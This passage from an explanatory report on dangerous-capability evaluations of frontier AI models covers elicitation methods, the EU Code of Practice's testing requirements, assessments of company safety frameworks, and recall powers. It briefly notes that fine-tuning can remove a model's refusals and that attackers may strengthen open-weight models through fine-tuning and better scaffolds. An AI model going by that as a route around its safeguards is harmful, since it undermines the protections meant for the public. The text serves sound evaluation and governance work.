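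| Method | What it captures that expert help doesn't | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the evaluator | Changes to the weights, including the removal of refusals | Scaffolds better than the one in the test |
| Safety margin from past gains | Improvements that nobody in the test thought of | Differences between models and between tasks |
| Trend from elicitation experiments | How fast the score is rising | Sudden advances and the work of other teams |

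Fine-tuning and assisted testing work best together. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should fine-tune a copy first, then measure all four scores on both the original and the fine-tuned weights. This doubles the amount of assisted testing, but testing only the original weights doesn't measure what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model and putting it in a better scaffold. The evaluator should report the two sets of scores separately, because the claim that expert assistance can stand in for future automation is about fixed weights.

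### What rules and company policies require

The EU's Code has the most detailed requirements. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety and security chapter gives the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Their evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must use scaffolds and tools that match what users are expected to have. Those scaffolds and tools include any software the developer plans or is considering for the model, and software already in use with similar models.

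The Code also says companies should consider any software that could foreseeably be built around a model, and apply a safety margin when they judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company could get good evidence about that accuracy by rerunning old weights in new scaffolds and counting the false alarms and misses.

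The Code includes experts on the evaluation team, qualified for example by a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field. The team also needs the time and budget to find software bugs and refusals that make scores too low, which covers part of the repaired score. Neither the Code's measures nor its appendix on evaluations mentions expert help as a substitute for future software.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the methods that eight AI developers reported for their own models. These methods include flexible token limits in security tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both elicit more capability from the current model using current software.

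Companies' safety policies are often too vague to settle a case like the invented one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and the policies often used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The scores measure the companies' written commitments as of late 2025, and their practice may be better or worse. If a policy doesn't specify which score to compare with its threshold, a company could choose whichever of 42.5% and 65% permits release.

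Shared industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum comes closer to treating expert help as a stand-in for future automation. The Forum, which cites the US government's draft guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1), distinguishes between easily fixed problems, limits that some attackers might overcome, and fundamental limits. It says companies may try to estimate how a model's abilities will develop with better elicitation, but should treat the results as indicative only. It also values tests that involve experts because they can examine complex scenarios in more depth, but it doesn't suggest using the experts' help to predict automation.

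An evaluator can still use assisted results under these rules. Companies that follow the Code have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, they have to update the report. In the invented case, the condition could be that some scaffold solves 20 of the 40 tasks without human help.

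For a hosted model, such an update could lead to new restrictions. The Code also lists withdrawal and recall as possible responses to unacceptable risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can take enforcement action, including recalls, from 2 August 2026. A recall can stop a company from distributing a model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.
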